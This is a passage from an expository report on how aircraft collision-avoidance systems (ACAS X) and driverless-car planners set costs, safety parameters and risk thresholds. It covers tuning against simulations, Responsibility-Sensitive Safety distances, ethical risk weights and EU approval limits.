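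The tests do support a narrower use of experts. A one-in-a-million rate can be an ordinary calibration question if the record is large enough, such as the number of failures of a common valve in a billion hours. If an expert does well on several such questions, there is some reason to trust their estimate for a similar valve. For an event without a record, analysts can split 10⁻⁶ into three failures with a probability of 1% each, and test the experts on similar rates, such as the 1.8% salmonella rate. But multiplying the three probabilities gives the right answer only if the failures are independent, and experts' scores on single quantities don't show how well they judge dependence. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared the skills, and in both, experts who scored better on single quantities tended to judge dependence worse.

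## Aircraft collision avoidance: encounter models and tuned costs

The designers of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, adjust some of its numbers until simulated flights go well. They don't require these numbers to be true, whereas an expert's estimate of a failure rate is supposed to be true even if nobody can check it.

Mid-air collisions are too rare to learn from by trial and error. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours. Airlines would have to fly about 300 million hours without a collision to show at 95% confidence that a new system has a lower rate.

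The present system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is compulsory on large transport aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades, and according to Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), nobody now knows the justification for some of them. Their paper, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed that engineers instead agree on a model and a set of costs, and let a computer derive the rules. The FAA began research in 2009 on ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which works this way.

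### How the system chooses its advice

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version, an MDP of two aircraft. The state consists of their difference in height, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they meet horizontally, and the current advice, including how soon the pilot will act on it. Every second, the system can give no advice, tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, strengthen that to 2,500, or reverse it. Each event has a cost:

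| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversal from climb to descend, or the other way round | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. These costs are hazard weights that make one near mid-air collision count as much as 100 alerts. The negative cost is a small reward for ending an alert once the danger has passed.

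Let *J*ₖ(*s*) be the lowest expected total cost from state *s* when the aircraft are *k* seconds from meeting. Then:

*J*ₖ(*s*) = minₐ [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′) ]

*C* is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *T* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. The computer uses dynamic programming: it starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, where the cost is 1 if their heights differ by less than 100 feet and 0 otherwise, and works backward one second at a time. This takes less than a minute for a grid of 8.7 million states and produces a table with the expected cost of every action in every state.

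In flight, the system looks up the expected cost of each action and picks the action with the lowest. In one simulated encounter, descending had an expected cost of 0.012, waiting 0.013 and climbing 0.020, so the system advised descending. The alert itself accounted for 0.01 of the 0.012.

### Radar data, assumed pilots and arbitrary costs

Radar data are the firmest source of numbers, but they were used mainly to test this early table, not to build it. In the table's MDP, an aircraft that isn't following advice has random vertical acceleration with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos assumed that value and noted that it could be estimated from radar data.

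For more realistic tests, they used an encounter model, a statistical description of how pairs of aircraft come close to each other. Their model was fitted to nine months of radar data and generates random encounters from 16 variables, such as airspace class and initial airspeed. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list several generations of such models, with data ranging from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 encounters at 134 sites.

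Even the largest of these records contains few near-collisions, partly because TCAS prevents them, so the model's dangerous encounters are based largely on data from harmless ones. There was too little radar data on drones to fit a model at all. Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the developers of ACAS Xu, the version for drones, used models of crewed aircraft instead.

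By convention, the early MDP assumes, as TCAS does, that the pilot responds to a first alert after exactly five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. Real pilots don't always comply. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, recounts the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where a Russian crew received a TCAS alert to climb and an instruction from the air traffic controller to descend. They followed the controller and hit a Boeing 757.

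Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say the costs were "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". In other experiments in the same report, they set the cost of an alert to 0.001 or 0.1. Castle's 2014 FAA presentation, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, still lists the original five values.

### When aircraft don't move as the model assumes

*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raised the concern that an inaccurate model could leave the system vulnerable in real use. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tested this by introducing two kinds of error.

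One was a wrong value for the random acceleration. They computed a table for 8 feet per second squared, then simulated aircraft with values from 0 to 15. Near-collisions became more common when the aircraft moved more erratically than the table assumed, but at every value the table did much better than TCAS. Alerts were rarest when the assumption was correct. They also kept the simulated aircraft at 8 and varied the value assumed in the table. Tables that assumed more erratic aircraft gave more alerts, and a wrong value made the results only slightly worse.

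The other error was in the structure of the model. They tested the tables on a million encounters from the radar-based model, in which aircraft turn and manoeuvre in ways that the MDP doesn't describe:

| System | Cost of an alert | Near-collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | none | 11,300 | 92.9% |
| Standard table | 0.01 | 875 | 93.2% |
| Robust table | 0.01 | 295 | 96.3% |
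| Robust table | 0.1 | 2,900 | 83.1% |

The robust tables are computed by assuming the worst of three acceleration values in each state, which is a simple case of worst-case planning over an interval. TCAS gave an alert in 93% of these encounters, so most of them must have been close passes, and the rates are weak evidence about ordinary flights.

TCAS had 13 times as many near-collisions as the standard table. In head-on encounters that matched the MDP's assumptions, TCAS had 169 per million and the table had 3, a ratio of about 56, although three events are too few for a precise figure. The wrong structure therefore seems to have removed much of the table's advantage, but far from all of it. The figure of 875 is also slightly optimistic, because it is the best result among the acceleration settings the researchers tried.

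In the last two rows, raising the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 avoids 132,000 alerts per million encounters and adds about 2,600 near-collisions, or one for every 51 alerts avoided. That ratio lies between those set by the two costs, under which a near-collision is as bad as 100 alerts and 10 alerts, respectively. Many of the avoided alerts were unnecessary, but some would have kept two aircraft apart.

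### Pilots who hesitate

In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the perfectly obedient pilot with one who has a 1/6 chance per second of responding after a first alert, and a 1/4 chance after a change of advice. They chose these fractions to give average delays of five and three seconds. Using a constant chance means the model doesn't have to track how long the pilot has waited. But it implies that the most likely delay is zero, and that about 13% of pilots take more than ten seconds to respond to a first alert.

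They tried two versions of the hesitant pilot. When the advice changes, one keeps following the old advice until responding to the new, while the other may stop following any advice. Half a million simulated encounters gave these rates of near-collisions per million:

| Simulated pilot | Table built for obedient pilots | Table built for hesitant pilots | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 58 | 59 | 113 |
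| Hesitant, keeps following old advice | 93 | 65 | 206 |
| Hesitant, may stop following any advice | 140 | 72 | 269 |

With the table built for obedient pilots, hesitation raises the number of near-collisions by 61% or 142%, depending on the version. The larger increase is from 58 to 140. A table that allows for hesitation has 72 near-collisions, only 24% more than 58, so most of the larger increase comes from wrongly assuming that pilots are obedient.

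The opposite mistake, planning for hesitant pilots when they are obedient, does little harm. The table built for hesitant pilots then has 59 near-collisions instead of 58, a difference well within the simulation's error of about 10%. It gives an alert in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS.

### Tuning against simulated flights

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how analysts tuned ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in nine rounds over 15 months. In each round they computed a table, simulated it, compared it with TCAS and changed the costs that seemed responsible for any bad results. They used TCAS's performance as the threshold and aimed to do at least as well on every measure.

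The collision risk estimates came from the radar-based encounter model, and the alert data came from more than 100,000 real TCAS encounters in 21 busy terminal areas. More than 80% of TCAS alerts happen during normal operations, and about half of those recorded in US terminal areas occur when aircraft pass each other with a planned 500-foot vertical gap.

The first three tables gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more commands to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight most. The analysts then raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. By the ninth round, ACAS Xa gave half as many alerts as TCAS (the paper's abstract says 59% fewer) and 28% fewer disruptive ones. Near-collisions fell to 1.48% of the number expected without any system, compared with 3.6% for TCAS. The system's own advice caused a little over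 half of the remaining near-collisions.

By 2014 a computer was doing much of the search. Castle describes a cycle of about 20 minutes in which the computer computes a table, simulates it and picks the next settings using a statistical approximation of the results so far. Every week, analysts say which of the best candidates they prefer, and the search objective changes to match, which is a simple form of learning weights from preferences.

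The search adjusts the random acceleration of aircraft as just another setting, like the cost of a reversal. The acceleration value began as a claim about how aircraft move, which radar data could confirm or refute.

The results also depend on which errors the simulation includes. The eleventh run was the first that analysts tuned for altimeter bias, and it gave 85% as many alerts as TCAS, up from 70% in the ninth. The twelfth brought this down to 67%. (Castle's counts include military and formation flights, so they are not directly comparable with those of Holland and colleagues.)

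On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, TCAS alerts so often that many pilots switch off its advice. Smith found the settings for cruising flight unsuitable there and ran a separate automated search. The search replaced several detailed weights with a broader one, which set how much collision risk and nuisance alerts each counted towards a single score. Somebody still had to choose that weighting, and Smith repeated the search with splits from 97.5/2.5 to 80/20.

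### Advice that nobody intended

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt the early version, with hesitant pilots, and examined it with a model checker. They found states in which the table gives no advice although a near-collision is likely. An alert adds a cost of 0.01 even when it comes too late to help, so giving no alert has the lower total cost in those states. A pilot might well prefer a late warning to a display that suggests there is no conflict. Such cases are rare, occurring with a probability of at most 0.3% from any starting state they considered.

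They also found split advice, where an alert stops and then starts again. In one case the table gave an instruction to climb, withdrew it, and a second later gave an instruction to descend. The costs, which are round numbers, may encourage this. A direct reversal has a cost of 0.01. Withdrawing the advice for a second earns a reward of 0.0001 and the new alert has a cost of 0.01, for a net cost of 0.0099. A difference of 0.0001 could therefore favour a more confusing sequence of instructions.

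With the same costs, tables computed on finer grids led to significantly more near-collisions and fewer alerts than the original table. Their expected cost was lower because they produced fewer alerts. The practical effect of counting a near-collision as 100 alerts therefore depends on how coarsely the grid divides height and speed.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore started with targets for near-collisions, alerts and the other measures, and had an algorithm search for costs that meet them or prove that none exist. On a finer grid, the search produced a new table. When they checked it and the original at high resolution, the new table had 20% fewer near-collisions and 1% more alerts.

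Jeannin, Ghorbal and Kouskoulas used a different kind of formal analysis to determine the geometric configurations in which a piece of advice is safe under precise assumptions. They compared the result with a version of the real ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem.

### Aircraft that cannot pass each other

Stroeve simulated the actual ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu software with sensor errors and pilots whose responses vary. In one encounter, a drone and another aircraft fly at the same speed on paths that converge at 45 degrees. Only the drone has ACAS Xu, and its remote pilot follows the guidance strictly, with a 12-second delay. The pilot turns the drone away as directed, steers back toward the planned route as soon as the guidance allows, and then has to turn away again, so the drone never gets past the other aircraft.

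Computer scientists call this livelock, when processes keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. It also happens with shorter delays, and when both aircraft follow the guidance. A faster drone got past after flying an extra 10.6 km. The aircraft in livelock stayed at least 1.4 km apart, so a test that counted only near-collisions would have missed the problem. The livelock occurs partly because the simulated pilot steers back immediately. In one run with random errors, the drone turned the other way and passed behind the other aircraft.

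For airliners, pilot behaviour usually affected the risk more than sensor errors or the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Pilot behaviour also had a large effect in von Essen and Giannakopoulou's analysis. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near-collision was 30,000 times as high with hesitant pilots (6.9 × 10⁻⁴) as with pilots who always reacted at once (2.3 × 10⁻⁸).

Stroeve also criticises the usual practice of simulating each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then adding a random height error to the final distance between the aircraft. A wrong altitude can also change the advice the system gives pilots. When Stroeve simulated the errors from the start, the estimated near-collision risk in encounters with turns rose by 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS. In encounters with changes of vertical speed, it rose by 20% for ACAS Xa and 8% for TCAS.

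Stroeve suspects that the designers tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. This is plausible but not proved. ACAS Xa starts with a much lower risk than TCAS in turning encounters, so the same number of extra near-collisions would be a larger percentage increase for ACAS Xa.

### Whether the costs have to be true

The designers defend tuned costs on the grounds that only the outcomes matter. Nobody has to believe that a near-collision is only 100 times as bad as an alert, which would be absurd as a moral judgement. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest plotting the results for many alert costs and choosing the one that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety. If the same costs produce different behaviour on a finer grid, there is also no single true value to find.

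The argument is sound, but it relies entirely on the simulation. Tuning can compensate for a crude MDP if the simulation is more realistic, but not for an error that the MDP and the simulation share.

If analysts had compared the pilot study's two ACAS X tables using only obedient simulated pilots, the collision risk would have looked the same, and they would have chosen the table built for obedient pilots because it gave fewer alerts. With hesitant pilots, that table has up to twice as many near-collisions as the other.

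As a precaution, Holland and colleagues checked safety with a separate European encounter model as well as the American one, and counted alerts using recorded encounters. But they relied on standard models of pilot response and sensor noise for both ACAS X and TCAS. An error in those models cancels out in the comparison only if it affects both systems equally, and the altimeter results suggest it may not. Stroeve therefore argues that regulators should test a system with different models from the ones its designers used.

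More simulation of the same kind would not help. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a description of the programme by a research computing centre in Massachusetts, mentions "billions of virtual test flight hours". That many hours can make the random error in an estimate tiny, but the estimate will still be wrong if the simulated pilots respond too quickly.

Outsiders can test the finished system but can't easily see what its designers assumed. According to Stroeve, the published standard for ACAS Xa sets out 362 algorithms in 489 pages, and the standards body distributes the tables separately. The standard doesn't include the MDP or the costs that the designers used to compute the tables.

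## Driverless cars: safe distances, crash probabilities and harm weights

Designers of driverless cars, like those of ACAS X, have to make assumptions about how people behave. One approach is to plan for a fixed worst case instead of estimating what other drivers will probably do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) takes this approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The aim of RSS is to prove that the car never causes a crash. It can't keep the car out of every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it.

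### The safe-distance formula

The simplest RSS rule concerns one car following another. The smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and then brakes by at least *b*, while the front car brakes by at most *B*. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s²:

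1. During the response time, the rear car travels 31 m and speeds up to 32 m/s.
2. It then needs 128 m to stop.
3. The front car stops in 56 m.

The safe gap is 31 + 128 − 56, or 103 m. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous spell begins with a gap that is just large enough and ends without a collision, so the next one also begins with a large enough gap.

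The proof contains no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe gap is 145 m. If its designers assumed 4 m/s², the car would keep a gap of only 103 m and, in the worst case that the formula describes, could hit the stopped car at 16 m/s (58 km/h). A 25% error in one parameter can therefore lead to a serious crash at a distance that was proved safe.

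Most of the 103 m comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², 39 m would be enough. Engineers can test how quickly their own car responds and how hard it brakes on a given surface, but they can't know how hard every car it follows can brake. A very large *B* covers almost any front car but requires much larger gaps. With *B* infinite, the formula gives the gap needed behind a stationary car, which is 159 m.

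Large gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If 5 m cars all travel at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,660 cars an hour with two-second gaps, 1,000 with 103 m gaps and 720 with 145 m gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore describe choosing the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulation should set them.

### Who chooses the parameters

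Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* leaves the values to discussions between industry and standards bodies, probably with help from regulators. *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for Intel's RSS software, describes the values as "not yet defined and open for discussion/regulation" but explains that the software needs initial values anyway. Users can change them, but until they do, the safe distance depends on defaults chosen by a programmer.

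Another option is to estimate the parameters from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), which describes a system for predicting vehicle motion, estimates acceleration and braking this way because they vary with the weather, road, vehicle and driver. It sets the response time on highways at 0.8 seconds, which would reduce the 103 m gap to 93 m.

Recordings show how hard drivers usually brake, which can be much less than the hardest they are able to brake. Suppose no driver in a set of recordings brakes harder than 5 m/s², and an engineer uses that as the limit for the front car. The formula then gives a gap of 69 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² in an emergency, a rear car following at that distance could hit it at about 59 km/h. An estimate based on normal driving may be good enough for predicting traffic, but a worst-case guarantee must account for the rare hard stops that short recordings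 are likely to miss.

Three calibration studies from 2020 and 2021, cited in *VLM-CASE* (2026), used recordings of everyday driving. They suggest that parameters matched to average drivers may be too lax in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in normal ones. Several research groups have therefore proposed adjusting the parameters as conditions change. This should help, but the guarantee then also depends on the car detecting a slippery road before it has to brake on one.

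### From safe distances to crash probabilities

RSS separates safe situations from dangerous ones, but it has no rule for dividing the risk that remains. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist can move left, which increases the risk to its own passengers, or right, which increases the risk to the cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner developed at the Technical University of Munich that makes this choice explicitly.

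The planner generates many possible paths and estimates a risk for each road user on each path. It then chooses the path with the lowest total cost, which includes delay and discomfort as well as risk. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation on the same planner, gives the timing: each path covers two seconds, and the planner starts again every tenth of a second. The risk to a road user is:

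*R* = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm if it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where each road user will be. For each moment, the network gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it, and the planner calculates how much of that distribution overlaps the space its own car would occupy. The calculation covers only uncertainty about where other road users will go, so it leaves out the risk to a cyclist the car's sensors miss.

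Geisslinger points out another error, which makes collision probabilities too low. The distributions ignore the edges of the road, so part of the probability falls in places a vehicle can't reach. If 20% of it lies behind a wall, the remaining 80% should be scaled up to 100%, which raises a collision probability of 0.004 to 0.005.

The planner also rates each path by its highest risk at any single moment. If a path has a risk of 0.001 at three separate moments, the planner uses 0.001, but the true total could be as high as 0.003. Geisslinger explains that the network's output doesn't show how the risks at different moments depend on each other, so the planner can't calculate the total exactly.

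### Harm estimated from crash records

The harm estimate starts with the change in speed that a collision causes. For road user A hit by road user B, it is:

Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

The masses are *m*, the speeds are *v*, and *α* is the angle between the directions of travel. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a stationary pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula converts this into harm:

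*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

This is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome here is whether anybody suffered an injury of at least level 3 ("serious") on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants *c* to data from the US government's Crash Report Sampling System, once for people inside vehicles and once for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

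That cut-off is an implicit hazard weight. A broken thigh bone and a death both count as 1, while a crash that causes only lesser injuries counts as 0. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this because they didn't want to decide whether death or a lifelong disability is worse. But fatal injuries make up a larger share of serious injuries at high speeds, so the curve may understate how much worse a fast crash is than a slow one.

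The records leave out crashes the police never hear about. Suppose cars hit 100 pedestrians at low speed and seriously injure two of them. If the police record both of those crashes and 38 of the others, the estimated chance of serious injury is 5%, when the true figure is 2%. At high speeds, where the police record nearly every crash, the estimate would be about right. The fitted curve would then overstate the harm of slow collisions and give the planner slightly too little reason to slow down.

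The planner also has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or what safety equipment it has, so it gives a car with five people the same harm value as a car with one. In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side appear more harmful than impacts on the passenger's side, because someone always sits in the driver's seat. A planner using the raw figures would favor hitting the passenger's side, even when a passenger is sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore made the two sides equal, which removes that bias but underestimates the harm to a lone driver hit on the driver's side.

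The model also ignores age, even though a collision that bruises a young adult can break an older person's hip. The designers left age out deliberately, in line with ethical guidelines against ranking people by personal characteristics, so more data would not change this.

The curve also causes a smaller error because it never reaches zero harm, even when the speed doesn't change. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because no collisions happen at zero speed change. But in the pedestrian example the car's speed changes by only 2 km/h, so the model probably assigns the passengers some harm that they wouldn't suffer.

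### When a weight decides who bears the risk

The planner combines the risks according to several ethical principles, each with its own weight:

- The Bayes principle favours the lowest mean risk.
- The equality principle favours small differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle favours the path on which the greatest possible harm is smallest, however unlikely that harm is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

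Suppose the planner has to choose between two paths, with these risks for two people:

| | First person | Second person | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Path 2 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.0035 | 0.005 |

Either path is defensible, and if they are otherwise the same, the planner's choice depends only on how it weights the first two principles. Path 2 lowers the mean risk by 0.0005 but raises the difference between the two people's risks by 0.005, so the planner chooses it only if the mean has more than ten times the weight of equality. With equal weights it chooses path 1, which has the higher total risk but doesn't leave one person with six times the risk of the other.

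Errors in the risk estimates can change the decision too. Suppose the mean counts five times as much as equality, so the planner chooses path 1. If the 0.006 should be 0.005, path 2 lowers the mean by 0.001 and raises the difference by 0.004. Path 2 is then better whenever the mean counts more than four times as much as equality, so the planner should have chosen it. Someone who sees only the final choice can't tell whether it came from the designers' ethics or from an error in the harm curve.

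### The first test and a survey to set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. They gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish planner, which accounts only for the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which does not account for risk. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, and put others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at lower risk.

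The other road users in these scenarios follow fixed paths and never react, so a driver who would normally brake for the planner's car may hit it from behind. The team left out the responsibility principle because only the planner's car can avoid a collision in such a simulation.

The equal weights were only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that the values for the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a social consensus among all road users, and did not propose any themselves.

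Geisslinger's dissertation tries to obtain the weights from an online survey, whose participants judged from the outside, without knowing which person they might be. One of its questions offers these options:

- Option A: the first person has an 80% chance of harm 0.6, and the second is safe.
- Option B: the first person has a 70% chance of harm 0.4, and the second has a 20% chance of harm 1.0.

Both have a mean risk of 0.24. The equality principle favours B, because the risks are closer together, and maximin favours A, because the worst possible harm is smaller. The answer therefore shows which of these two principles matters more to the participant. After nine such questions, a program finds the weights that best fit the answers.

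Averaged over 247 participants, the weights were 53.5% for the mean, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted the answers of 81% of participants without contradiction, compared with about 7% of random answers. This suggests that the principles describe how most of these people decided, although comparison with random answers is a weak test.

The averages are much weaker evidence of what society wants. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German and young. They also disagreed widely, and their weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise, not a consensus that everyone accepts, and suggests asking people in future whether they could agree to a given set of weights.

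Another problem is that a maximin weight of 34.7% represents a different trade-off on the road from the one participants judged in the survey. In the sample question, the maximin principle compares the harms 0.6 and 1.0 directly. In traffic, where collision probabilities are tiny, the maximin term would be much larger than the others, so the planner raises the harm to a power chosen to bring the term's average size closer to theirs.

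### What the weights changed

Geisslinger ran the 2,000 scenarios again with the survey weights and with each principle alone. These are the total harms from the simulated crashes:

| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
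| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Including risk in any sensible form roughly halved the standard planner's harm. Using the survey weights instead of the selfish planner barely changed the total but strongly affected who was hurt. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 1.91 lower, while harm to the planner's own car was 0.51 higher and harm to the remaining road users, mostly people in vehicles, was 1.07 higher. Most of the increase therefore fell on those other road users, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the planner's own car.

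Used on its own, maximin led to more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, even though its purpose is to protect whoever is worst off. This is probably because it ignores how likely each harm is.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since few scenarios ended in crashes. The test also measures harm with the same curve the planner uses, so it can't reveal an error in that curve. The ACAS X simulations had the same weakness.

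Unlike with ACAS X, outsiders can check this planner, because the university has made its code public. According to the repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. Anyone with that equipment can change a weight and see how it affects who is hurt in the simulations.

### How much risk one manoeuvre may carry

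The maximum acceptable risk is a threshold that applies to each path separately. The planner may choose a path that exceeds this threshold only if every available path does, and it then considers only risk, not delay or comfort. In one example, with no threshold, the car overtakes a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but with a threshold of 10⁻⁷ it stays behind the scooter.

A lower threshold doesn't always make the car safer. With the survey weights, total harm in the 2,000 scenarios changed as follows:

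| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.73 |

Geisslinger attributes the increase at the end to the simulated traffic, which doesn't react when the car slows down or stops. Real drivers would often brake, so the best threshold on a real road could be lower than 10⁻⁵, but the simulation can't show how much lower.

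A threshold per path is also hard to compare with an accident rate. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so a car that was always exactly at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ would have an expected harm of 0.018 per hour, equivalent to one serious injury every 56 hours. In practice the risk is usually far below the threshold, but the threshold alone doesn't show how far.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (Geisslinger et al., 2023) makes a first attempt to derive an acceptable risk. It weighs risks against benefits, as regulators do for medicines, and compares driverless cars with other ways of travelling. It also allows for ethical and psychological influences on whether people accept the cars. Basing the threshold on how people already travel is better than picking a power of ten. But trains and motorcycles carry very different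 risks, so the result depends on which comparison the analyst considers fair. People may also put up with a dangerous form of transport because they have no alternative, even if they don't find its risk acceptable.

### Probabilities that may be arbitrary

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, start from limits on how often a car may hit pedestrians. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. They derive the limits from Swedish injury data and an estimate of total hours driven, and allow one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each further 10 km/h, until it allows only one impact per billion hours at speeds above 40 km/h. These limits act as hazard weights, as the severity classes for aircraft do.

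They then divide the permitted rate of impacts by how often pedestrians get in the way. On an urban road with a speed of 70 km/h, they assume this happens once in 10,000 hours. The limit for impacts between 10 and 20 km/h is one in a million hours, so the car may have such an impact in at most 1% of these encounters. In an earlier study that they cite, a braking system had a 5% chance of such an impact when braking from 60 km/h, so a car with that system would have to drive more slowly on this road.

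To show that a new car stays within a 1% limit, Krook and colleagues propose proving formally that it never hits a pedestrian if its sensing, planning and control all work as specified. They then allow each of the three to violate its specification with some probability. They say these probabilities are "assigned arbitrarily", as long as their sum doesn't exceed the limit.

An impact requires sensing, planning or control to fail, and the probability that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if one fault disables all three. The engineers could allow 0.5% for sensing, 0.2% for planning and 0.3% for control, or divide the 1% differently, and the argument would still hold. Each figure is a requirement for one component, so a poor split makes the car harder to build without making it less safe. The Munich planner's 0.004, by contrast, is a claim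 about a particular person's risk, so an arbitrary value there would be wrong.

The other inputs to the safety case don't have this protection. If pedestrians appeared once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, the limit on that road would drop from 1% to 0.1%, and a car designed for 1% could have ten times the permitted rate of impacts. The proof also assumes a maximum speed for pedestrians. The 1% is already fully divided among the three components, so if somebody runs faster than the model allows in 0.5% of encounters, the total could reach 1.5% even though every component meets its specification. Krook and colleagues state that they have no evidence for their assumptions about pedestrians and roads, and that someone must check these assumptions before the car drives on real roads.

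## Driverless cars: the accident rate required for approval

To sell driverless cars in the European Union, a manufacturer needs accident-rate limits that an approval authority will accept. The EU's published example is one death per ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This limit covers deaths from every cause, whereas the 10⁻⁹ limit for airliners applies to one failure condition at a time. Krook and colleagues derived their own limits on how often a car may hit pedestrians.

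### What the EU rule requires

The figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Point 7.1 of its Annex II requires the manufacturer to ensure that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable safety risks" throughout its life. A risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service.

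Under point 7.1.1, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and must take into account any available information on accidents, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the art. The 10⁻⁷ appears only in a footnote, as an "indicative" figure, and manufacturers may use other metrics and methods. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation but not Annex II, so the footnote is unchanged.

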